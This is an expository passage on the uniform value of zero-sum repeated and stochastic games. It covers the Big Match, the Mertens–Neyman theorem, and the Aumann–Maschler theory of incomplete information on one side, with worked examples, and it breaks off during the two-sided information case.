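# The uniform value of zero-sum stochastic games with a fully informed player who controls the state

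## What is a repeated game with a changing state, and what is its uniform value?

In a zero-sum repeated game, two players with exactly opposed interests play many times, and the payoffs of the separate stages are averaged. If every stage is the same game, the value and the best way to play are the same as in the single game, as Laraki and Sorin (2013) note in their survey *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*. The theory therefore studies games in which the payoffs at each stage depend on a state, a parameter from a finite list. In the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, both players see the state and their actions make it change. In the games that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied in the 1960s, chance draws the state once and for all and only one player learns it. The games treated here combine the two. The state changes, one player always knows it, only that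 player's actions affect it, and the opponent has to infer it from whatever is revealed during play.

In such a game, each action affects the current payoff and may also affect later ones, by changing the state or revealing what the player knows. Researchers study what the game is worth when it lasts a long time, and whether each player can secure that amount without knowing when it will end.

A single stage with a known state is a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row, Player 2 at the same moment picks a column, and the number in the cell is what Player 2 pays Player 1. Suppose Player 1 gets 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they differ. Whichever row Player 1 settles on, an opponent who foresees it has a column that pays 0. Tossing a coin avoids this: Player 1 then expects 1/2 against either column, and Player 2 can toss a coin too and concede no more than 1/2. Game theorists call a lottery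 over actions a mixed action. John von Neumann's minmax theorem extends the example to every finite matrix. If x and y are mixed actions of the two players and g(x, y) is the expected payoff, then

max_x min_y g(x, y) = min_y max_x g(x, y),

and this common number is the value of the matrix game.

### The general model

Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir built the standard framework for games with many stages. In their *General Model of Repeated Games* (2015), a single lottery at every stage selects what each player learns, the payoffs and the next state. Its odds depend on the current state and the two players' actions. They make the model this general because even assuming that players see each other's moves is restrictive. A player might see only the payoff, or even less.

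In symbols, with finite sets throughout, the model consists of

- a set K of states, sets I and J of actions for Players 1 and 2, and sets A and B of signals for Players 1 and 2;
- a payoff function g that attaches a number in [0, 1] to each triple (k, i, j) of a state and two actions;
- a transition rule Q that attaches to each (k, i, j) a probability distribution on K × A × B;
- an initial probability distribution π on K × A × B.

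Before the first stage, chance draws a triple (k_1, a_0, b_0) from π. Player 1 learns the signal a_0 and Player 2 learns the signal b_0. At stage t, the players simultaneously choose actions i_t and j_t, and the payoff is g_t = g(k_t, i_t, j_t). Chance then draws (k_{t+1}, a_t, b_t) from Q(k_t, i_t, j_t), Player 1 learns a_t, Player 2 learns b_t, and stage t + 1 begins. The players do not directly observe the state or the payoff. Coulomb stresses in *Games with a Recursive Structure*, a chapter based on a lecture by Mertens, that signals are a player's only source of information, so a player knows the state only if the signals reveal it.

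At stage t, Player 1 remembers the private history (a_0, i_1, a_1, …, i_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). A strategy σ of Player 1 assigns a mixed action to every such history, and a strategy τ of Player 2 does the same for every history of Player 2's own signals and actions. π, Q, σ and τ determine the probability of every course of play, and so the expected payoff at every stage.

The signals and transitions determine the kind of game. If each player's signal consists of both players' actions and the new state, the game is Shapley's stochastic game. If Q never changes the state, only Player 1's initial signal reveals it, and all later signals reveal only the actions, the game is Aumann and Maschler's repeated game with incomplete information on one side.

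A player who does not see the state can still hold a belief about it, meaning a probability distribution over K, and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two states, high and low, and Player 2 believes the state is high with probability 1/3. Player 1 knows the state and plays an action T with probability 4/5 if it is high and 1/5 if it is low. Player 2 then expects to see T with probability (1/3)(4/5) + (2/3)(1/5) = 2/5. After seeing T, Player 2 raises the probability of high to (4/15)/(2/5) = 2/3, and after seeing the other action lowers it to 1/9. The average of these two beliefs, with weights 2/5 and 3/5, is the original 1/3. If the state then stays the same with probability 3/4 and switches with probability 1/4, the belief 2/3 becomes (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/4) = 7/12 for the next stage.

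This calculation uses the numbers 4/5 and 1/5 from Player 1's strategy. As Laraki and Sorin point out, a player in the real game does not know the opponent's strategy and so cannot compute the posterior. The calculation still matters because a player who wants a guarantee has to do well against every opponent, including one who happens to use the right numbers.

### From the value of a finite game to the uniform value

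The simplest way to evaluate a stream of payoffs is to average the first n. Let γ_n(σ, τ) be the expected value of (g_1 + … + g_n)/n. Only finitely many pure strategies matter in a game of n stages, so by the minmax theorem the game has a value v_n, called the n-stage value. Alternatively, play can continue forever, with stage t given the weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1, and a small λ means patient players. By an extension of the minmax theorem, this game also has a value, called the discounted value v_λ. If v_n converges as n grows, and v_λ converges to the same number as λ goes to 0, that number is the limit value of the game.

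The limit value is roughly what a game is worth to two players who know that they will play a million stages. It does not determine how they should play if they know only that the game will be long, since a strategy that is optimal for a million stages may be poor for two million. The uniform approach addresses this problem by fixing the strategy before the length. Renault's lecture notes *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2015) give the following definitions.

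Player 1 guarantees a number v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy σ and a stage n_0 such that γ_n(σ, τ) ≥ v − ε for every n ≥ n_0 and every strategy τ of Player 2. Player 2 guarantees v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy τ and a stage n_0 such that γ_n(σ, τ) ≤ v + ε for every n ≥ n_0 and every σ. The maxmin is the most that Player 1 can guarantee and the minmax is the least that Player 2 can guarantee:

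maxmin = sup_σ liminf_n inf_τ γ_n(σ, τ),  minmax = inf_τ limsup_n sup_σ γ_n(σ, τ).

If one number v is open to both players in this sense, v is the uniform value. (Laraki and Sorin put slightly more into the word maxmin. They also require that Player 2 can answer each σ with a single τ that holds the average down to the maxmin, up to ε, at all large n.)

Every game with a uniform value has a limit value. Suppose Player 1 guarantees v. Then for every ε > 0 there are a strategy σ and a number n_0 such that σ secures at least v − ε in any game of n ≥ n_0 stages. Since v_n is the most that Player 1 can secure in the n-stage game, v_n ≥ v − ε. If Player 2 also guarantees v, the same reasoning gives v_n ≤ v + ε for all large enough n. Since ε was arbitrary, v_n converges to v, and therefore a game has at most one uniform value. By the same argument, whether or not a uniform value exists, v_n lies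 between the maxmin and the minmax for large n, up to a small error.

For the discounted values one writes the discounted payoff as a mixture of ordinary averages. With ḡ_n for the average of the first n payoffs, rearranging the sum shows that

Σ_t λ(1 − λ)^(t−1) g_t = Σ_n λ² n(1 − λ)^(n−1) ḡ_n,

and the weights on the right again add up to 1. The averages with n < n_0, over which σ promises nothing, have total weight at most λ²n_0²/2. So σ secures at least v − ε − λ²n_0²/2 in the discounted game, and the last term vanishes as λ goes to 0. With n_0 = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, for instance, it comes to 0.005. The mirror argument for Player 2 completes the proof that v_λ also converges to v. The converse fails, and the standard example needs only two actions a side.

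### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced this game in 1957. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, describe it as a contest in prediction. At each stage Player 2 chooses L or R and Player 1 tries to predict the choice, with a point for each correct prediction. But as soon as Player 1 predicts L, the match is over, and the payoff of that stage repeats at every later stage. If T stands for predicting L and B for predicting R, the payoffs to Player 1 are:

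| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

This game has three states: the match is still on, it has ended at 1, or it has ended at 0. Both players always know which state they are in. Game theorists call the two final states absorbing because play never leaves them.

For every n and every λ, the values v_n and v_λ equal 1/2. If Player 2 tosses a fair coin at every stage to choose between L and R, the expected payoff at each stage is 1/2 whatever Player 1 does. Player 1 can also guarantee 1/2 in the n-stage game, by induction on the number of stages left. Suppose m stages remain and the game with m − 1 stages has value 1/2 per stage. If Player 1 plays T with probability x, the expected total over the m stages is xm + (1 − x)(m − 1)/2 against L and (1 − x)(1 + (m − 1)/2) against R. Both equal m/2 when x = 1/(m + 1). In the discounted game, the same calculation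 gives x = λ/(1 + λ) at every stage.

So the optimal probability of T depends on how much of the game is left, and shrinks to 0 as the horizon grows. This is not a problem if Player 1 knows the horizon. But suppose Player 1 does not know it and uses the discounted strategy for λ = 0.01, which plays T with probability 1/101 at each stage. If the opponent always plays R, Player 1 gets 1 per stage for 100 stages on average and 0 at every stage after that, so the expected average payoff over 10,000 stages is at most 0.01.

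No other fixed probability does better. If x is positive, the average falls to 0 in the long run when Player 2 always plays R, and if x is 0, always playing L gives 0 at every stage. Renault adds that Markov strategies, in which the probability x_t of playing T depends only on the stage number, cannot guarantee more than 0 either. If the sum of the x_t is infinite, Player 1 is certain to play T eventually, so Player 2 always plays R. If the sum is finite, Player 2 plays R until the remaining x_t add up to less than ε, and L from then on. Absorption before the switch gives 0, absorption after it has probability below ε, and L gives 0 without absorption, so the long-run average is at most ε. To guarantee more than 0, Player 1 must therefore respond to Player 2's past actions.

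Player 2 can guarantee 1/2 with the coin toss, and Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, gives a short proof that no strategy of Player 2 guarantees less. Fix a strategy for Player 2, and let q_t be the probability that Player 2 picks L at stage t when Player 1 has played only B so far. If no q_t exceeds 1/2, Player 1 plays B forever. Otherwise Player 1 plays B until the first stage at which q_t exceeds 1/2 and plays T there. Either way, the expected payoff is at least 1/2 at every stage. The minmax is therefore 1/2, and the remaining question is whether Player 1 can also guarantee 1/2.

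David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that Player 1 can. Let m be the number of times Player 2 has played R so far minus the number of times Player 2 has played L, and fix a positive integer M. Their strategy plays T with probability 1/(m + M + 1)². When Player 2 has mostly played R, Player 1 has been collecting points and has no reason to risk ending the match, so T becomes rare. When Player 2 has mostly played L, Player 1 has earned little, but a Player 2 who keeps playing L stands to lose 1 forever, and T becomes likely. Renault proves that against every strategy of Player 2 and for every n the expected average is at least

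M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

With M = 99 this is at least 0.49 from stage 9,900 on.

The proof has two halves. As long as the match is on, m cannot fall below −M, because at m = −M the strategy plays T for certain. So by the time the match ends, the stages already played have earned Player 1 at least half a point each, less M/2 points overall, and this accounts for the term M/(2n). The other half concerns the payoff at which the match ends. Credit Player 1 with 1/2 at each stage while the match is on, and afterwards with the final payoff, 0 or 1. An induction on the stage number shows that the expected credit is always at least c(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). If Player 2 opens with L, the match ends at 1 with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise play continues as if M were smaller by one; if Player 2 opens with R, the match ends at 0 with that same probability, and otherwise continues as if M were larger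 by one. The induction goes through because

1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) c(M − 1) = c(M) and (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) c(M + 1) = c(M).

So the Big Match has the uniform value 1/2. Renault also remarks that the values v_n and v_λ do not change if Player 1 cannot see Player 2's actions. But while the match is on, Player 1 then learns only that it is still on, so every strategy is equivalent to a list of probabilities x_t or a lottery over such lists. By the argument against Markov strategies, no such strategy guarantees more than 0. The maxmin drops to 0 while the minmax stays at 1/2, so the game has a limit value but no uniform value.

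Researchers are still studying how much of the past Player 1 must remember. Hansen and colleagues prove that in any finite stochastic game whose state both players see, strategies that are optimal up to ε need only about log n memory states during the first n stages, even if the opponent can read the memory. In the Big Match, a finite memory that the opponent can read is worthless.

### Games in which both players see the state

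Like the Big Match, every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value if both players observe the current state and the past actions. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that every game with finitely many states and actions has a limit value, and that for small λ the discounted value v_λ is a power series in some fractional power of λ. Mertens and Neyman (1981) then proved in *Stochastic games* that the uniform value exists. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) gives the following version of the theorem. Let v(z) be the limit of the discounted values from initial state z. For every ε > 0 there are a strategy for each player and a number N such that, from every initial state z and for every n > N, Player 1's strategy secures an expected average of at least v(z) − ε over the first n stages and Player 2's strategy concedes at most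 v(z) + ε. The same strategies also work for the infinite game. Player 1 secures v(z) − ε even if the payoff is the lower limit of the averages, and Player 2 concedes at most v(z) + ε even if it is the upper limit.

Their strategy generalises Blackwell and Ferguson's idea. At each stage Player 1 plays an action that would be optimal in the discounted game for some λ, and revises λ as the game goes on. In Renault's version, Player 1 keeps a running score, adds to it the latest payoff minus the discounted value of the state just reached (plus a small constant), and uses a smaller λ when the score is higher. Player 1 therefore becomes more patient after good payoffs and gives more weight to the short run after bad ones. In the Big Match, a smaller λ means a smaller probability of T, which is how Player 1 should respond to a run of R. Bewley and Kohlberg's result matters here because the target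 changes with λ and could in principle drift forever. Their power series rules this out, because the changes in v_λ have a finite sum as λ decreases to 0 along any sequence.

All of this requires both players to see the state, because each player's strategy is to take an action at every stage that is optimal for the current state. Player 2 cannot follow this strategy without knowing the state, and if only Player 1 knows it, Player 1 reveals information about it by playing differently in different states. In the general model, even the limit value may not exist. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, constructed a game with seven states and two actions per player in which v_λ does not converge. He also adapted it to the case in which one player sees the state and the other receives no signal about it, so the limit value can fail to exist there too. For versions of the Big Match in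 which only one player knows the payoff table, Sorin, in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)*, proved that the maxmin, the minmax and the limit of v_n all exist but that the uniform value may not. Which parts of the Mertens–Neyman theorem still hold when one player does not see the state, and what must be true of the player who does?

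## How does a player use a secret that never changes?

In Aumann and Maschler's game, chance draws a state k once from a distribution p on K, and only Player 1 learns it. The players play the same matrix game G^k at every stage, with payoffs G^k(i, j) = g(k, i, j). Both know p and all the matrices. After each stage both see the two actions, but Player 2 does not see the payoff, which could reveal the state. Aumann and Maschler developed the theory of this game in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968 (Neyman 2012, *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*).

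Laraki and Sorin describe a trade-off for Player 1. Using the information gives Player 1 more ways to play the current stage, but revealing it reduces Player 1's advantage later. Aumann and Maschler's solution depends only on the non-revealing value u(p), which is the value of a one-stage game in which neither player knows the state. This equals the value of the average matrix G(p) = Σ_k p^k G^k.

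### Three games with two states

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) uses three small games from Aumann and Maschler's work. In each, Player 1 chooses T or B, Player 2 chooses L or R, and the payoff is 0 unless they choose (T, L) or (B, R). The names in the table are descriptive labels, and p is the probability of state 1.

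| | (T, L) in state 1 | (B, R) in state 1 | (T, L) in state 2 | (B, R) in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiding game** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Revealing game** | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Mixed game** | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The average matrix has an entry a at (T, L), an entry b at (B, R) and zeros elsewhere. If a and b are both positive or both negative, its value is ab/(a + b), because playing T with probability b/(a + b) gives Player 1 that expected payoff against either column, and Player 2 can prevent Player 1 from getting more by playing L with the same probability. Otherwise the value is 0, because one row has no negative entries and one column has no positive entries.

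In the hiding game a = p and b = 1 − p, so u(p) = p(1 − p). Let p = 1/2. If Player 1 plays T in state 1 and B in state 2, the expected payoff at the first stage is 1/2, which is optimal if there is only one stage (Renault 2006, *Jeux répétés à information incomplète*). But this reveals the state to Player 2, who then answers T with R and B with L, so the payoff is 0 from the second stage on. If Player 1 instead ignores the state and tosses a coin at every stage, the expected payoff is always 1/4, and Player 1 can do no better over a long game.

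In the revealing game, the payoffs have the opposite signs and u(p) = −p(1 − p). If Player 1 ignores the state, he expects −1/4 per stage at p = 1/2. If he plays B in state 1 and T in state 2, he gets 0 at every stage, which is the highest payoff in the game. Player 2 learns the state from the first action but cannot use this to lower the payoff.

The mixed game is harder. Here a = 3p − 2 and b = 3p − 1, so

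u(p) = (3p − 1)(3p − 2)/(6p − 3) if p < 1/3 or p > 2/3, and u(p) = 0 if 1/3 ≤ p ≤ 2/3.

At p = 1/2, Player 1 can secure only u(1/2) = 0 by hiding the state. Revealing it also yields 0 on average, because the matrices for states 1 and 2 have values 2/3 and −2/3, and each state has probability 1/2. But Player 1 can secure 1/6 by revealing part of the information.

The revealing and mixed games have payoffs outside [0, 1], but this makes no difference, because adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number changes u, the n-stage values and the uniform value in the same way and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. For example, adding 2 to every payoff of the mixed game and then dividing by 4 puts them all in [0, 1] and changes the value from 1/6 to 13/24.

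### Moving the opponent's belief

Suppose Player 1 draws a message s from a finite set, with probability x^k(s) in state k. The overall probability of s is λ_s = Σ_k p^k x^k(s). By Bayes' rule, anyone who knows these probabilities and hears s updates the belief p to p_s, where p_s^k = p^k x^k(s)/λ_s. The new beliefs average to the old one, that is, Σ_s λ_s p_s = p.

Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma is the converse. Take any beliefs p_s, and any positive weights λ_s adding up to 1, such that Σ_s λ_s p_s = p. Then the odds

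x^k(s) = λ_s p_s^k / p^k

lead to exactly these beliefs with exactly these probabilities. (If p^k = 0, state k never occurs and its odds do not matter.) To check this, note that for each k the x^k(s) add up to Σ_s λ_s p_s^k / p^k = 1. The overall probability of s is Σ_k λ_s p_s^k = λ_s, and Bayes' rule gives λ_s p_s^k / λ_s = p_s^k. So Player 1 can send Player 2's belief to any finite set of points whose weighted average is p, and to no others.

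Player 1 can always secure u(p) by ignoring the state and playing an optimal mixed action of G(p) at every stage. Player 1 can improve on this by using the splitting lemma to choose beliefs p_s and weights λ_s, drawing s with the odds above, and then playing an optimal mixed action of G(p_s) at every stage without consulting the state again. Given s, the state has distribution p_s, so the expected payoff at every stage is at least u(p_s). Before the draw, it is at least Σ_s λ_s u(p_s). The largest such average, over all ways of splitting p, is the concavification Cav u(p), which is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere.

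Player 1 therefore guarantees Cav u(p). The strategy secures this amount at every stage, so the guarantee needs no ε and no minimum game length. Hence v_n(p) ≥ Cav u(p) for every n.

In the mixed game, u rises from −2/3 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/3, stays at 0 until p = 2/3 and then rises to 2/3 at p = 1. It is convex on the first stretch, so Cav u replaces it there by the straight line from (0, −2/3) to (1/3, 0). From p = 1/3 onwards, u lies below the straight line from (1/3, 0) to (1, 2/3) until the two meet at p = 1. Hence

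Cav u(p) = 2p − 2/3 for p ≤ 1/3, and Cav u(p) = p − 1/3 for p ≥ 1/3.

At p = 1/2 this is 1/6. The point 1/2 lies on the second line, so the right split is between that line's endpoints, 1/3 and 1. The beliefs must average to 1/2, so the belief moves to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and to 1 with probability 1/4. The message "low" leads to belief 1/3, and "high" leads to belief 1. By the formula, Player 1 draws "low" with probability (3/4)(1/3)/(1/2) = 1/2 in state 1 and (3/4)(2/3)/(1/2) = 1 in state 2, and otherwise draws "high".

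After "low", the average matrix has −1 at (T, L) and 0 everywhere else, so Player 1 plays B at every stage. After "high", the state is certainly 1, and Player 1 plays T with probability 2/3 at every stage. "High" has probability 1/4 and gives an expected payoff of 2/3 against either L or R, so it contributes 1/6. "Low" contributes 0 against L. It also contributes 0 against R, where the payoff is 2 if the state is 1 and −1 if the state is 2, because "low" occurs with state 1 with probability 1/4 and with state 2 with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is therefore 1/6 at every stage, whatever Player 2 does.

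Renault observes in the 2006 notes that the argument holds whether or not Player 2 learns the message s, so Player 1 never has to announce it. In the mixed game Player 2 learns it gradually. A single T proves that the state is 1, while the belief moves towards 1/3 over a long run of B's. Renault also points out that the reasoning applies to every zero-sum game in which the maximiser is fully informed. If Player 1 can guarantee f(p) for every p, then Player 1 can also guarantee Cav f(p), so the value of such a game is a concave function of p.

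After the first lottery, Player 1 makes no further use of the secret. But if the state keeps changing, the optimal strategy typically reveals information repeatedly, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues explain.

### Why Player 1 cannot secure more

The other half of the theorem is that no strategy of Player 1 does better in the long run. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves this in three steps. First, Player 1 can earn more than the non-revealing value at a stage only by acting differently in different states. Second, doing so moves Player 2's belief, and third, the total amount that belief can move is limited.

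Fix a strategy σ of Player 1, and let p_t be the belief of a Player 2 who knows σ and has seen the first t stages. Since the state does not change, the expected value of the next belief is always the current one. Probabilists call such a process a martingale. It has the consequence that, for each state k,

E[(p_{t+1}^k − p_t^k)²] = E[(p_{t+1}^k)²] − E[(p_t^k)²].

If one adds this up over the first n stages, everything on the right cancels except the last term and the first. What remains is E[(p_n^k)²] − (p^k)², and since p_n^k lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p^k, this is at most p^k − (p^k)² = p^k(1 − p^k). The expected sum of all the squared movements is therefore bounded, however long the game. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of the movements themselves is at most √n · √(p^k(1 − p^k)). Write ‖q − r‖ for the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of q and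 r. Then

(1/n) Σ_t E‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ (1/√n) Σ_k √(p^k(1 − p^k)),

where t runs from 0 to n − 1.

Next, compare the movement of the belief with the way Player 1 uses the information. After some history, let σ^k be the mixed action that Player 1 plays in state k, and let σ̄ = Σ_k p_t^k σ^k be the average action, which is what Player 2 expects to see. After an action i, Bayes' rule gives the new belief p_t^k σ^k(i)/σ̄(i). If one subtracts p_t^k, multiplies by the probability σ̄(i) of seeing i, and adds up the absolute values over i and k, the result is

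E‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ = Σ_k p_t^k ‖σ^k − σ̄‖,

where the expectation is conditional on the history. On the left is the information that Player 1 reveals at this stage, and on the right the information that Player 1 uses. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that Player 2 gives the high state probability 1/3 and that Player 1 plays T with probability 4/5 in the high state and 1/5 in the low one. Then both sides equal 8/15.

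Now let Player 2 play, at each stage, an optimal mixed action of the average matrix G(p_t). If Player 1 played σ̄ in every state, the expected payoff of the stage would be at most u(p_t). Player 1 actually plays σ^k in state k, and since payoffs lie in [0, 1] this changes the expected payoff by at most Σ_k p_t^k ‖σ^k − σ̄‖, which is the expected movement of the belief. The beliefs average to p and Cav u is concave, so E[u(p_t)] ≤ E[Cav u(p_t)] ≤ Cav u(p). Averaging over n stages gives

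γ_n(σ, τ) ≤ Cav u(p) + (1/√n) Σ_k √(p^k(1 − p^k)).

This holds for every strategy σ, including the optimal one of the n-stage game. Together with the lower bound, it yields

Cav u(p) ≤ v_n(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + (1/√n) Σ_k √(p^k(1 − p^k)).

With two equally likely states, the sum equals 1, so the value of a 10,000-stage game exceeds Cav u by at most 0.01. For payoffs outside [0, 1], the error term grows in proportion to the largest absolute payoff.

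### How Player 2 plays without knowing the strategy

v_n converges to Cav u(p), but the proof does not yet give Player 2 a guarantee, because Player 2's strategy there depends on Player 1's strategy σ through the belief p_t.

Player 2 can also guarantee Cav u(p). Player 2 fixes a number N, divides the game into blocks of N stages, and plays an optimal strategy of the N-stage game in each block, ignoring what happened in earlier ones. Player 1 may remember the earlier blocks, but they contain no information about Player 2's future lotteries, so the expected average payoff in each block is at most v_N(p). An unfinished last block has little effect on the average in a long game. Player 2 therefore guarantees v_N(p) for every N, and hence Cav u(p), since v_N(p) comes as close to Cav u(p) as one likes. Since both players can guarantee Cav u(p), it is the uniform value of the game, which completes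 the proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem.

Player 2 also has an explicit optimal strategy, whose error shrinks as the game goes on. It comes from a theory of games with vector payoffs that began with Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Player 2 does not know the actual payoffs, but sees all the actions and so can calculate what the average payoff so far would be in each state k. These averages form a vector z with entries z^k, and Player 2 aims to keep all the entries low at once.

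Cav u is concave, so some flat surface (a straight line when there are two states) touches its graph at p and never goes below it. The target ℓ^k is the height of this surface at the point where state k is certain. Then Σ_k p^k ℓ^k = Cav u(p), and Σ_k q^k ℓ^k ≥ u(q) for every belief q. If Player 2 can keep the average payoff in every state k to at most ℓ^k plus a small error, the expected average is at most Cav u(p) plus that error.

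At each stage Player 2 calculates the excess z^k − ℓ^k in every state where it is positive, and counts 0 for the others. If there is no excess anywhere, any action will do. Otherwise Player 2 divides the excesses by their sum, treats the resulting weights q as if they were a belief, and plays an optimal mixed action of G(q). Whatever Player 1 does, the q-weighted average of the next payoffs is then at most u(q) in expectation, and u(q) ≤ Σ_k q^k ℓ^k. So the next payoff vector tends to pull z back towards the targets. If d_t is the distance after t stages from z to the set of vectors that meet all the targets, and M bounds the length of the payoff vectors, then

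E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ (t/(t + 1))² E[d_t²] + 4M²/(t + 1)².

By induction, E[d_t²] ≤ 4M²/t, so the expected distance is at most 2M/√t. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this strategy is optimal for Player 2 in the repeated game.

In the hiding game with p = 1/2, the line that touches Cav u at 1/2 is horizontal, and both targets are 1/4. Player 2 tracks the share of stages at which the players chose (T, L), which is the average payoff in state 1, and the share at which they chose (B, R), which is the average payoff in state 2. If only the share of (T, L) exceeds 1/4, Player 2 plays R. If only the share of (B, R) does, Player 2 plays L. If both exceed 1/4, by e and f respectively, Player 2 plays L with probability f/(e + f).

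Player 2 needs no such bookkeeping in the mixed game with p = 1/2. The line p − 1/3 gives the targets 2/3 in state 1 and −1/3 in state 2, and Player 2 can meet both by playing L with probability 2/3 at every stage. Each row then gives an expected payoff of 2/3 in state 1, and the rows give −4/3 and −1/3 in state 2. The overall expected payoff is never above (2/3 − 1/3)/2 = 1/6, so v_n(1/2) is exactly 1/6 for every n.

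Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, compare the two kinds of strategy for Player 2, one that responds to payoffs without knowing σ and one that responds to beliefs and requires knowing σ. The difference matters when the players care about something other than the long-run average. They allow any payoff unaffected by changes to finitely many stages, such as whether the frequency of some event exceeds a threshold. They prove that the most Player 1 can secure is still the concavification of the non-revealing value, and that Player 1 still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But Player 2 may no longer have stage payoffs to respond to. Player 2 can hold any known strategy of Player 1 down to the concavification, but may have no single strategy that does so against all of them, and they construct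 such a game with no value.

The uniform value is still Cav u(p) if Player 2 does not see Player 1's actions but receives a signal whose probabilities depend on the state and both actions. As Renault explains in the 2015 lecture notes, only the definition of u changes. Player 1 may now use different mixed actions in different states without revealing anything, provided that, whichever column Player 2 plays, the signals have the same probabilities in every state with positive probability under p. The non-revealing value u(p) is the most Player 1 can guarantee in one stage with such actions, or −∞ if there are none. In the proof in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011), Player 2 again steers a vector of average payoffs below a list of targets.

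### How fast the advantage disappears

Renault proves in the 2006 notes that v_n(p) is non-increasing in n, so Player 1's advantage from a finite horizon never grows with the number of stages. In the hiding game at p = 1/2, Player 1 can get part of this advantage by tossing a coin until the last stage and then using the secret, when revealing it can no longer reduce later payoffs. This earns 1/4 + 1/(4n) on average. The general upper bound is 1/4 + 1/√n, which allows a much larger advantage.

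Shmuel Zamir found a game in which the advantage really is of order 1/√n. The payoffs, as Neyman gives them, are these:

| | L in state 1 | R in state 1 | L in state 2 | R in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability of state 1. Player 1 guarantees 0 in the average matrix by playing T and B with equal probability, and Player 2 concedes no more than 0 by playing L with probability (2 − p)/4. So u and Cav u are 0 everywhere, and any gain Player 1 makes in n stages comes from the finite horizon. Suppose that at belief p Player 1 plays T with probability 1/2 + δ/(2p) in state 1 and 1/2 − δ/(2(1 − p)) in state 2. Player 2 then sees T half the time and moves the belief to p + δ after T and to p − δ after B. States 1 and 2 contribute 3δ and −2δ to the expected payoff against L, and −δ and 2δ against R. Player 1 therefore earns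 δ against either action, which equals the size of the change in Player 2's belief.

Player 1 should therefore keep the belief moving for as long as the game lasts. If every step has size δ = 1/(4√n), the belief follows a random walk whose standard deviation after n stages is 1/4. If the belief starts at 1/2 and n ≥ 4, it stays more than δ away from 0 and 1 throughout with probability above one half. If it comes within δ of either end, Player 1 returns to the coin toss and earns 0 from then on. The average payoff is at least 1/(8√n), so no general bound can shrink faster than 1/√n.

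The number of states also affects the error. With d equally likely states, the sum Σ_k √(p^k(1 − p^k)) equals √(d − 1), so the bound is useless unless the game has more stages than states. Neyman replaces this factor by √(2H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ_k p^k log p^k is the entropy of the initial belief, a measure of how much Player 2 has to learn. Entropy cannot rise on average as Player 2 learns, and Neyman bounds the movement of the belief at each stage by the entropy lost at that stage. With payoffs in [0, 1], 1,024 equally likely states and 1,000 stages, the older bound on v_n − Cav u is slightly above 1, and the entropy bound is about 0.12. Neyman also constructs games with d states, for every d up to 2^n, in which the error is at least a constant times √(log d)/√n, so for large d the entropy bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

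## What happens when both players hold secrets?

Aumann and Maschler also studied the game in which Player 2 has a secret too. Chance draws two parameters independently, k from a distribution p on K and l from a distribution q on a second finite set L. Player 1 learns only k and Player 2 learns only l. The state (k, l) never changes, and the players play its matrix game G^{k,l} at every stage. They see each other's actions but not the payoffs. Each player uses the other's actions to update a belief about the parameter they were not told. Player 2's belief about k starts at p, and Player 1's belief about l starts at q.

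If both players ignore their secrets, they are playing the average matrix Σ_{k,l} p^k q^l G^{k,l}, whose value is the non-revealing value u(p, q). Player 1 can split p as before to reach beliefs at which u is high on average, and Player 2 can split q to make u low on average. The lowest average Player 2 can reach this way is Vex u, the largest convex function that is nowhere above u and the counterpart of the concavification. Below, Cav_p concavifies in p with q fixed, and Vex_q convexifies in q with p fixed.

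### What each player can guarantee

Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns found both guarantees in 1967:

maxmin = Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q),  minmax = Vex_q Cav_p u(p, q).

The game has a uniform value only where the two formulas agree. If L has only one element, Vex_q has no effect, and both reduce to Cav u.

One inequality in the first formula follows from the theorem for one secret. If Player 1 ignores k, the game becomes one in which only Player 2 is informed, with matrices Σ_k p^k G^{k,l}. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem with the roles reversed, Player 1 can guarantee Vex_q u(p, q) in this game. Since this holds for every p, Player 1 can first split p to guarantee Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q).

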